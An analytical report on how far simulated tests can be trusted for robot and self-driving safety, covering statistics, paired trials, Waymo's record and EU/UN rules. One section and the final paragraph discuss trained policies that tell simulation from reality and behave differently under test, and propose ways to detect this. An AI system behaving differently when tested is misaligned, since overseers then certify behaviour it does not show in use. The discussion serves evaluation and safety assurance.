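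Only six tasks appear in both versions of the benchmark, so some of the disagreement may also come from policies being good at different things. On those six, Liu and colleagues found that the policies typically made much less progress on the robot than in the simulator when hanging up mugs, inserting tubes or sorting objects. The differences were smaller for stacking bowls and sweeping blocks, and the policies on average got further on the robot when filling a pen holder. This fits the general weakness of simulators in contact and precise alignment.

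### Why correlation falls as policies converge

The range of real scores has a large effect on the correlation, even if the simulator stays the same. Suppose each simulated score is the real score plus a constant offset $c$ and an error $e_i$ that differs from policy to policy and is unrelated to the real score:

$$S_i = R_i + c + e_i.$$

Let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation of the real scores and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. The offset has no effect on the correlation. The covariance between simulated and real scores is $\sigma_R^2$, and the standard deviation of the simulated scores is $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}$, so

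$$r = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

With a simulator error of 10 points, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.89 when the real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.71 when the standard deviation is 10, and 0.45 when it is 5.

The spread of the real scores could account for most of the contrast between WorldComposer and RoboDojo. The real scores in WorldComposer have a standard deviation of about 24 points, and by the formula a correlation of 0.91 implies a simulator error of about 11 points. The same error would give a correlation of only 0.41 with RoboDojo's standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.13 among its eight weaker policies, whose standard deviation is 1.4 points. RoboDojo has the lower mean absolute error, at 3 points compared with 8, but that is because its policies nearly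 always fail both in simulation and on the robot, and any sufficiently hard simulator would reproduce those failures. Neither correlation nor mean absolute error is a fair measure of a simulator unless the spread of the real scores is reported with it.

Having few real trials lowers the correlation further. With 45 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, even a perfect simulator would show a correlation of about 0.94 if the policies' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, and only about 0.56 if the standard deviation were 5 points.

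Policies' success rates are likely to converge as a robot fleet collects real data. Early on, a team may be choosing between policies that succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and a year later between policies at 93%, 94% and 95%. The correlation between simulated and real scores would then fall even if the simulator, the robot and the workplace had not changed. To find out whether the simulator has become worse, the team could rerun some of its old, weaker policies in simulation and on the robot. If the correlation recovers when they are included, the narrow range of success rates probably caused the drop. The simulator would still be no more useful for choosing between the new policies.

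If the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two policies gets the higher simulated score 92% of the time when they differ by 20 points on the robot, and 64% of the time when they differ by 5. Choosing the wrong policy matters less when the two are similar, so the average loss from following the simulated scores is about the same in both cases, at 1.6 and 1.8 points. MMRV is based on this reasoning, but it can mislead when failures are rare. Choosing a policy that succeeds 98% of the time over one that succeeds 99% of the time lowers the success rate by only one point, which MMRV would record as 0.01, but it doubles how often the robot fails.

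Successive versions of one policy may be easier to compare than the formula implies. If the simulator overestimates one version's performance, it will probably overestimate the next version's for the same reason, and the shared error cancels out when the two are compared. With a real difference of 5 points and a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the better version scores higher in simulation 87% of the time, up from 64% when the errors are uncorrelated. But training can also change how a policy exploits the simulator, and the two walking policies that scored alike in simulation but differently on the robot show that small changes in training can matter.

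### Policies that can tell the simulator from reality

The probe results showed that co-trained policies usually carry information about whether a scene is real or simulated, which could undermine a simulated test. If a policy can distinguish the two settings and has learned that different actions work in each, it may behave differently in the test than on the real robot, so the test would measure behaviour the robot doesn't use at work. Ordinary training could produce this difference without any intention to deceive, because it rewards the policy for choosing whatever action suits the setting.

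This is an inference from how the policies are built and trained. None of the validation studies described here measured whether their policies could distinguish the simulator from reality, or whether real scores were harder to predict for the policies that could. Their results therefore don't show that this ability is harmless.

The strongest reason to doubt this concern is that a policy's ability to tell the simulator from the real world isn't enough to make simulated scores misleading. Cui and colleagues' simulator looks nothing like a real room, yet its scores matched the robot's well. Their policy had learned only from real recordings, so it had not learned a separate behaviour for the simulator. The concern applies mainly to policies trained on both kinds of data, especially where the simulator's physics differs from the real world's and calls for different actions. Even then, a change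 in behaviour would hurt the ranking only if it affected some policies more than others. If it raised every simulated score by 10 points, it would add to the constant $c$ and leave the correlation unchanged.

REALM's results after heavy fine-tuning are the closest thing to supporting evidence. After 20 simulated demonstrations per task, the policies' weaknesses in the simulator no longer matched those on the robot. The policies may have learned behaviors specific to the simulator, or they may have become worse at following instructions everywhere. Only new real-world trials of the fine-tuned policies could distinguish between these explanations.

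A direct test could use several policies with an added input that labels the environment, like the one that improved co-training. The team would run each policy in the simulator twice, once with the label set to "simulated" and once with it set to "real", and check which set of scores better predicted the ranking on the robot. If the "real" label predicted better, the usual test would be measuring the wrong behaviour. The absolute scores would be hard to interpret, because a policy using its real-world actions in a simulator with the wrong friction might fail only because of that mismatch. The mismatch could also distort the ranking if some policies had adapted more closely to real friction than others, so the team would need to repeat the test with the simulator's physics corrected.

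## Weighing simulated safety tests against real trials

Suppose a team has tested its policy in 100 real situations and a million simulated ones. It can combine the two by running the simulator on the same 100 situations the robot faced, measuring how the simulated results differ from the real ones, and using that difference to correct the safety estimate from the million simulated trials. Pooling all the results would give the real trials almost no weight and leave the simulator's errors in the estimate, while ignoring the simulated trials would waste useful information.

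### Correcting the estimate with paired trials

Suppose a robot is tested in 100 situations drawn at random from its normal work and fails in 10 of them. In simulated copies of those situations, the same policy fails in the same 10 and in 10 others, a 20% failure rate. In a million more simulated situations from the same kind of work, it fails 16% of the time. The 100 situations were therefore probably harder than average, and 10% is probably too high an estimate of the robot's real failure rate.

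Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Let $F$ be 1 if the robot fails in a situation and 0 if it succeeds, and let $G$ be the same for the simulator. With $n$ paired trials and so many simulated ones that the simulator's average failure rate, $\theta$, is practically exact, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar F - \beta\,(\bar G - \theta),$$

where $\bar F$ and $\bar G$ are the averages over the paired trials. Its variance is

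$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{Var}(F) - 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(G)\Big].$$

This is smallest when $\beta = \text{Cov}(F,G)/\text{Var}(G)$, and substituting that value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\,(1-r^2),$$

where $r$ is the trial-by-trial correlation between real and simulated results. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.67. The corrected failure rate is 10% minus half of 4 points, or 8%, and it is as precise as an estimate from 180 real trials alone. At $r = 0.9$, 100 real trials are worth about 526, and at $r = 0.5$ they are worth 133.

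In this example, the simulated failure rate is twice the corrected real one, but this doesn't make the estimate less accurate because a constant error cancels out. Even a simulator with a large sim-to-real gap can make the estimate more precise if the situations that are hard in simulation are also hard for the real robot.

A high correlation between policies doesn't guarantee a high $r$. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), the simulator ranked five policies in the same order as 45 real trials of each did, although every policy scored higher in simulation. That ranking compares only the five averages, so it would be the same even if each policy's simulated failures came in completely different trials from its real ones. In that case $r$ would be near zero, and the simulated trials would add nothing to the estimate for any one policy.

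### Savings on robots and cars

Prediction-powered inference is closely related to the control-variate method. Its basic form sets $\beta$ to 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the mean difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials. As *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out, this estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, but it can be noisier than one from real trials alone. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the method multiplies the variance by $2(1-r)$, so it reduces variance only when $r$ is above 0.5. Leaving out the correction is worse, since confidence intervals from uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method.

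In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up and places about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a digital model of each object from a single photograph and added objects that existed only in simulation. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, $r$ was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by over 25%. For a version of π0, $r$ was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

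When the team dropped the hardest of π0's four starting positions, $r$ fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly shown that position to be hard, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences among the other three. Correlation across policies also falls as their real scores get closer together.

In theory, the control-variate method saves a fraction $r^2$ of the real trials, which would be 52% and 35% for these two policies. The measured savings were smaller, probably in part because Badithela and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and used intervals that hold for any number of trials. They found the usual control-variate intervals can miss the true value too often with few real trials.

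Trial-by-trial correlation is hard to achieve with a robot arm. Many policies choose actions partly at random, and a small difference in lighting or in an object's position can turn a success into a failure, so even two real trials from the same starting point may end differently. To raise $r$, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed on the robot and in the simulator, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

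The largest saving comes from driving. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, took 138 real drives through intersections, rebuilt each one in a simulator from its recordings, and measured the closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation was 0.995, and adding 781 simulated drives cut the variance by 82.9%. The 138 real drives were then worth about 807. By the formula for unlimited simulation they would have been worth over 13,000, but with only $k$ extra simulated trials the variance falls by the factor

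$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2.$$

Even with a perfect simulator, the 138 drives could not have been worth more than 919, the total number of real and simulated drives. The correlation was probably so high because each simulated drive started from a recording of the real one, and because the distance to other cars depends heavily on where those cars are.

A four-legged robot gave a much weaker result. Over 200 paired runs, the simulated error in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real error, so the simulator was almost useless. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the improved estimate without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the 40 or 50 paired runs used to train the network. The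 variance fell by only 6%, and about 13 more real runs would have achieved the same reduction.

### Common failures and rare ones

Many teams have only a simulated failure rate and a record of real work, without paired trials. They can combine the two using the weights from the sliding-block problem. They only need to change the variance of a single real trial to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the real failure rate.

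The table compares two kinds of failure. The robot drops a part in 10% of trials, and the simulator's estimate of that rate is typically off by 3 percentage points. The robot injures someone in one trial in a million, and the simulator's error in estimating that rate is as large as the rate itself.

| Real trials | Weight on the simulator for dropped parts | Weight on the simulator for injuries |
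|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

For dropped parts, real trials soon make the simulator almost irrelevant. For injuries, the simulator still has nearly all the weight after 10,000 trials, even though its relative error is more than three times as large. The weight is high because the real trials contain so little information about injuries, so it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate.

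Paired trials don't solve this problem. If the robot doesn't fail in any of them, $F$ is always zero, so its covariance with the simulated result is also zero and the simulation can't improve the estimate. Even when there are some failures, $r$ tends to be low, including for simulators that seem good. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of situations, and the simulator reproduces 80% of those failures but also fails in 2% of the situations where the robot succeeds. Then $r$ is only 0.47, and 100 real trials paired with simulation are worth 129 real trials alone.

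A team can get around this by measuring something that varies in every trial, such as the robot's closest distance to a person, but it must then work out how often a close approach leads to a collision. Luo and colleagues designed their method for average performance and left rare, severe outcomes to later work.

Real trials alone are a slow way to rule out rare failures. The limit of roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure also applies to hours of work, if failures occur at a constant rate. To rule out a rate above one in a million hours at 95% confidence, a fleet needs about three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take more than ten years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of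 miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

Evidence from before the road tests can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the few beliefs an assessor can defend and assumes the least favourable case that fits them. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Under the conservative method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

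Simulated tests can supply part of that initial confidence, so a strong simulated record could replace many real miles. But a team that overtrusts its simulator would stop testing much too early. If the initial confidence should have been 10% instead of 90%, the 69 million miles would be about a seventh of what the method requires.

### What an update does to the record

The three million hours must all come from the same policy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots works 24,000 hours a month and gets a new policy every month. Under this rule, its record never grows beyond 24,000 hours, which is enough to rule out failure rates above about one in 8,000 hours. Some changes that leave the network untouched also count as a new version. *Physical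 AI* notes that a different control rate or observation history alters the system under test.

Updating the policy therefore gives simulated tests more weight again, even for common failures. In the example with dropped parts, the simulator's weight had fallen to 1% after 10,000 real trials. If none of those trials count for the new policy, the weight returns to 100% and falls to 50% after 100 new trials. If a tenth of the old trials count, the weight starts at about 9%.

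The team also knows less about the simulator's error at this point, because it measured that error with the old policy. Training can change the error, especially if the new policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics. The team should therefore run some new paired trials before it relies on the old correction. A hundred trials would be enough to detect a large change in the error for common failures, but would provide almost no information about rare ones.

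How much of the earlier record should still count after an update seems to depend on the size of the update. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much should count when a car moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving adds less and less. They changed only the driving conditions and left software updates to future work.

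Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new software version needs to drive after the old one has driven 69 million without a death. It needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old version, 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the calculation assumes no initial confidence in the new version apart from the comparison with the old one.

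A very long safe record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose an assessor knows only that policies from a new training process are usually at least as safe as those from the old process. If an old policy proves exceptionally safe, this may be one of the cases where the new policy is less safe, and it could be much worse. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that a safe record can't reduce confidence in this way if the assessor is equally confident that the new version is at least as safe, however safe the old one was. One change that can justify such confidence is adding an independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle when it detects danger. Unless the monitor causes failures of its own, the new system can fail only where the old one did.

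Under that condition, and with a practically unlimited safe record for the old version, the lowest justified confidence in the new one is approximately

$$c = \frac{\phi}{\phi + (1-\phi)\,e^{-\lambda T}},$$

where $\phi$ is the confidence that the change did no harm, $\lambda$ the failure rate to rule out and $T$ the new version's hours without a failure. At that rate, the chance of getting through $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. (The approximation assumes that the developers' own target is far below $\lambda$.) With no new hours, $c$ equals $\phi$, so even an endless old record can't make an assessor more confident in the new version than in the change itself. If $\phi$ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about 750,000 new hours. If $\phi$ is 80%, it takes about 1.6 million.

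Retraining a whole network fits this condition badly, because it can change the robot's behaviour in any situation. A team could estimate $\phi$ from its own history, by checking how many earlier updates passed the simulated tests and then did worse on the robot. But 20 updates are too few to justify 99% confidence, and they would mostly cover common failures.

Old trials can also help without any assumption that the new policy is safer. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,000 test results from each of five earlier driving policies to predict how well a policy would do in a given situation. They then corrected its predictions with 200 tests of the current policy. This cut the variance by 38.4%, making the estimate as precise as one from about 325 tests of the current policy alone. Misleading old results make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because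 the correction comes only from the current policy. However, the experiment used a more detailed simulation in place of real driving. The method also estimates averages, so it has the same weakness with rare failures.

### Whether to trust simulated rare events

Many engineers consider simulation the only practical way to test for rare failures, since few fleets can wait for them to occur. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, gives the usual reasons for using simulators: they can repeat a dangerous situation exactly, run many versions of it at once, and test each software change without putting anyone at risk.

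But if real accidents are too rare to test on, they are also too rare to check the simulator against. The simulator can give false confidence if it understates the danger, or false alarms if it overstates it. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, so there is little evidence about which simulator errors change the result of a safety test.

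Simulators are also probably worse at modeling accidents than ordinary work. A collision involves sudden contact, which simulators model badly. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), the other drivers in simulated traffic often crash aggressively and don't attempt an emergency response. Learned simulators also tend to predict success even when the robot's actions should lead to failure, which *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls failure insensitivity. Extra training on failures raised the share of failures that one model recognized from 53% to 70%, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the test recordings were also in its training data.

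Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated safety results on a real test track. A self-driving car turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated halfway. Of the cases unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the cases safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases, and they cover only one scenario.

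The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases, but the result can't support a claim of one failure in a million, because a case that was safe in simulation still had a 6.7% chance of being unsafe. Engineers can check on a track whether a simulated failure is real, but they can't check a million simulated successes that way. Simulation is therefore more trustworthy for finding rare failures than for measuring how often they happen.

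Measuring the failure rate also requires knowing how often each dangerous situation occurs in real use. A team can test much faster by simulating only these situations, but if it misjudges their frequency by a factor of ten, its estimate of the failure rate will be off by the same factor. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that neither testing chosen scenarios nor driving ordinary miles is always better.

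One way to address the validation problem is to check the simulator's components separately. An accident usually requires several things to go wrong, each much more common than the accident itself. Suppose a person steps in front of a warehouse robot once in 1,000 hours, the robot's camera misses one such person in 100, and its backup sensor then fails one time in 10. Together, these rates produce one collision in a million hours, but engineers can measure each one with a few thousand hours or trials.

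The multiplication is only right if the backup sensor's failure rate was measured in cases that the camera missed. Suppose instead that engineers test the two sensors separately and find that each misses one person in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together once in 10,000 encounters. But if all the misses happen in thick dust, which is present in 2% of encounters and makes each sensor fail independently half the time, both fail together once in 200 encounters. That is 50 times as often, even though each separate measurement was correct. Testing components therefore works best when engineers already suspect the common cause and include it in the tests.

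Another reply is to base tests on real accidents and near misses. *TRACE* (2026) rebuilds car crashes in a simulator from official crash reports. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) starts with a failure found in simulation, searches recordings of real driving for matching scenes, and runs the system on them. This tests whether a perception error also occurs with real sensor data, but a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

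Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than injuries. If a robot has 1,000 near misses for every injury, an injury rate of one in a million hours means a near miss every 1,000 hours. The fleet of 100 robots would record about 24 a month. Engineers could replay each one in the simulator, check that the simulated robot stops at the same distance from the person, and then have the person step out half a second later. If the simulated robot regularly stops earlier or later than the real one did, they know its simulated accident rate is wrong too.

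However, the robot avoided the accident in every near miss. A simulator that reproduces near misses well can therefore model successful emergency stops, but it may not model failed ones as well. Some failures also happen without a near miss first. If a robot can't detect a person lying on the floor, it won't brake or swerve, and its log may contain nothing unusual until the robot hits someone.

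## Simulated evidence in safety rules and release decisions

Regulators of automated vehicles have written the most detailed rules on when a simulated safety test counts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a company needs official approval to sell driverless shuttles or self-parking cars in the European Union. The company has to show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than a human-driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It can use simulation for part of the evidence, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road, but only if the simulator passes a credibility assessment.

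### Checking the simulator

The manufacturer first sets out the vehicle's operational design domain, which means the roads, weather, speeds and times of day it is built for. It then chooses scenarios that cover this domain as far as possible and compares simulated results with real ones. It can compare how often the sensors detect an object, the vehicle's position and speed, and the moment it starts to brake. The manufacturer also has to identify the settings that most affect the simulated results, estimate how uncertain those results are, and add a safety margin where necessary. If a simulated shuttle stops 1.5 metres from a pedestrian and the figure could be off by a metre either way, the test doesn't show that a real shuttle would stop at least one metre away.

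The assessment ends by defining the range of uses for the simulator, so evidence from dry streets at 30 km/h would not justify simulated tests in snow. Simulation also can't replace the physical tests that the regulation lists. In one, the vehicle follows a car that brakes hard to a standstill. In another, a pedestrian dummy walks out from behind an obstruction in a car park.

The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold for agreement between simulation and reality, but must justify both. The authority must check the documents and can choose whether to run its own physical tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes the EU rule as general and qualitative, and finds that credibility assessments depend largely on what companies report about their own models. This reliance is a particular problem when a simulator contains models from outside suppliers.

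The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs just as well in other scenarios, but no set of tests can show this. Simulators are probably least accurate in accidents, which are also the hardest scenarios to validate. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't show that its test verdicts match those from real-world tests.

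### What lapses after a change

The regulation sets no expiry date for the simulator's validation, although the certificate for the manufacturer's safety management, meaning its procedures for finding and fixing risks, expires after at most three years. The manufacturer must keep every simulator version that produced data for certification, describe what changed between releases and trace each result to the version that produced it. But the manufacturer may carry over results from earlier assessments. The vehicle's software identifier must change when an update alters a function the regulation covers, and any change to the sensors or their installation requires further assessment.

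Whether old simulated results still count after an update depends heavily on whether the manufacturer thinks the update changed a relevant function. This is hard to judge for a retrained network.

The credibility assessment may soon matter for many more vehicles. Since 2022, the EU has let manufacturers register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking. It adds technical requirements for parking but does not change the credibility assessment.

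### The UN regulation

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a separate agreement that includes the United States.

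Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, countries under the other agreement are expected to start bringing the global regulation into national law, but they can decline if they explain why.

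Japan's representative explained that the UN rules depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must show that their virtual tests meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A June proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a requirement to document each simulator's scope and limitations. The rules set no minimum level of realism, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation vendor rFpro. The simulator's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers must explain any differences between simulated and real results.

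Simulation might also have a larger role in official checks than it does under the EU rule. Assessors can run confirmatory tests of a manufacturer's claims, and the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the draft, would allow virtual tests within the simulator's scope. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test will contain the same modelling errors as the original evidence. It could expose a mistake in the paperwork or a badly chosen scenario, but not a wrong friction model.

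Many details are still undecided. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, a guidance document went to the UN forum in November, and a second phase of work will cover simulator credibility, monitoring and driving systems that consist of a single network. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack a provision for assessing them. A parallel plan would allow virtual tests under other vehicle regulations, but its unresolved issues include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

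### Reports from the road

Once a vehicle is in use, the European Commission's rules require its manufacturer to report serious collisions without delay. The manufacturer has a month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the approved conditions or failing to come to a safe stop when necessary. Every year it must show that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before its release. For example, the fleet might make six emergency stops per 1,000 km when the simulator predicted two. The regulation doesn't specify how large such a mismatch must be to invalidate the earlier simulated tests.

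The manufacturer must also report new safety-relevant scenarios, which engineers can then add to the simulator. This is the clearest way to use road experience in simulated testing, but it only works for events that someone notices.

Near misses could give an earlier warning than crashes. An October 2026 European Commission presentation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). Time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but recognizing a crash is easier than predicting how often crashes will happen. The data also comes from human drivers, and a driverless car that reacts faster might safely keep a distance that would be risky for a person.

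Road data has limits as evidence too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines classifiers, the parts of a driving system that decide what an object is. It shows that when the road data lacks detail, even a statistical method designed to be conservative can support unjustified claims. For example, a record of total errors may not show whether most involved pedestrians at night.

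### Waymo's tests and road record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its safety methods and its crash record. It checks new software against a list of acceptance criteria before release, and much of the evidence on collisions comes from simulation.

In simulated tests published in 2022, Waymo put its software into reconstructions of fatal crashes, in the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It compared the software with a model of a human driver who is always sober and attentive. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model avoided 62.5%. Those percentages would fit 12 and 10 crashes out of 16, a difference of only two, so the tests are better evidence that the software can handle such conflicts than that it outperforms an ideal human driver.

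Waymo also used simulation to fill gaps in its early road record. When a safety driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts that Waymo reported for 2019 and the first nine months of 2020, 29 happened only in these simulations. Errors in how the simulator predicted other drivers' reactions could have made the cars look safer or less safe than they were.

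By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole process works, including track tests, gradual expansion and monitoring, but weaker evidence about simulation alone. The miles also cover many software releases, so few of them apply to any one release under the strict rule that only the tested version counts. The 127 million miles are also well short of the 275 million needed for a standard claim about deaths.

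A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses, even after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software that December. The update had presumably passed the company's own tests, so those tests probably predicted the cars' behavior around stopped school buses poorly. Crash statistics would not have shown the problem, because passing a bus rarely causes a collision.

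A direct check of Waymo's simulator would compare the collision rate it predicted for each release with the rate on the road. The public crash totals don't allow that comparison.

### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers most factory and warehouse robots and some home robots, and sets specific requirements for controllers that keep learning, which it describes as having self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers must consider the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and make it possible to correct the robot at any time. Learning must not change safety function settings in ways that could create a hazard. If a learning system performs a safety function itself, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop, an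 independent body must assess it.

The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the credibility assessment for vehicle simulators. A manufacturer can put simulated results in its technical file, but has no set procedure for showing that they match the real robot's behavior. Updates may also receive less scrutiny than under the vehicle rules. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it increases the danger, so a planned monthly retraining might not qualify.

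The main ISO standards are ISO 10218 for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Both rely largely on protective functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force. Neither seems to cover how to validate a simulator or when a retrained policy needs new tests.

If a certified scanner stops an arm whenever a person comes within reach, that person's safety depends much less on the policy or on simulated tests of it. The scanner works like the independent monitor that can only stop a vehicle, so most of the safety evidence can remain valid after a policy update.

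Stopping a robot or limiting its speed and force works less well as a safeguard when stopping is dangerous or doesn't prevent the harm. A humanoid that loses power on stairs will fall, and ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A home robot can leave a stove on or hand someone the wrong medicine without moving too fast or pressing too hard. In those cases safety depends on the policy's decisions, and manufacturers have little guidance on how far to trust simulated tests of those decisions.

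### What the rules could miss

The vehicle rules are best at catching new operating conditions. A manufacturer that wants to add snow or motorways has to extend the approved conditions and show that the simulator is valid there. A gradual change within those conditions, such as a new style of road marking, is easier to overlook.

Software changes are a harder case because a simulator that was accurate for the old policy may be wrong for the new one. The rules cover a change of version, but the manufacturer may reuse its earlier validation. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through companies' internal processes, partly to avoid approving each model update again, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Full approval every month would probably be impractical. Requiring a modest number of new paired trials after each retraining might be a better compromise.

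Slow drift can go unnoticed in the annual figures because manufacturers normally report them as averages per hour or kilometre. Suppose 5% of a fleet's cars have misaligned sensors that double their rate of minor incidents. The fleet's overall rate then rises by only 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from one year to the next, the manufacturer would need about 6,400 incidents a year. If it looked at the misaligned cars separately, it would need only enough driving by those cars to expect about a dozen incidents at the normal rate. Grouping the data by vehicle age and time since calibration would help much more than collecting more averaged data. The EU rule requires annual reports of maintenance problems, but a part can wear for a long time before anyone records a problem.

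A policy that behaves differently in simulation could also pass. The EU rule lets manufacturers validate a simulator by checking its parts separately, such as the camera model and the vehicle's motion. The policy doesn't have to be running during these checks, so they can't show whether it reacts differently to simulated images. Tests of the whole system would show a difference in the scenarios they cover, but engineers might blame the physics and adjust the wrong part of the simulator. The compulsory track tests partly guard against this because they measure the policy's real behaviour, but they cover only a small fraction of the situations manufacturers test in simulation.
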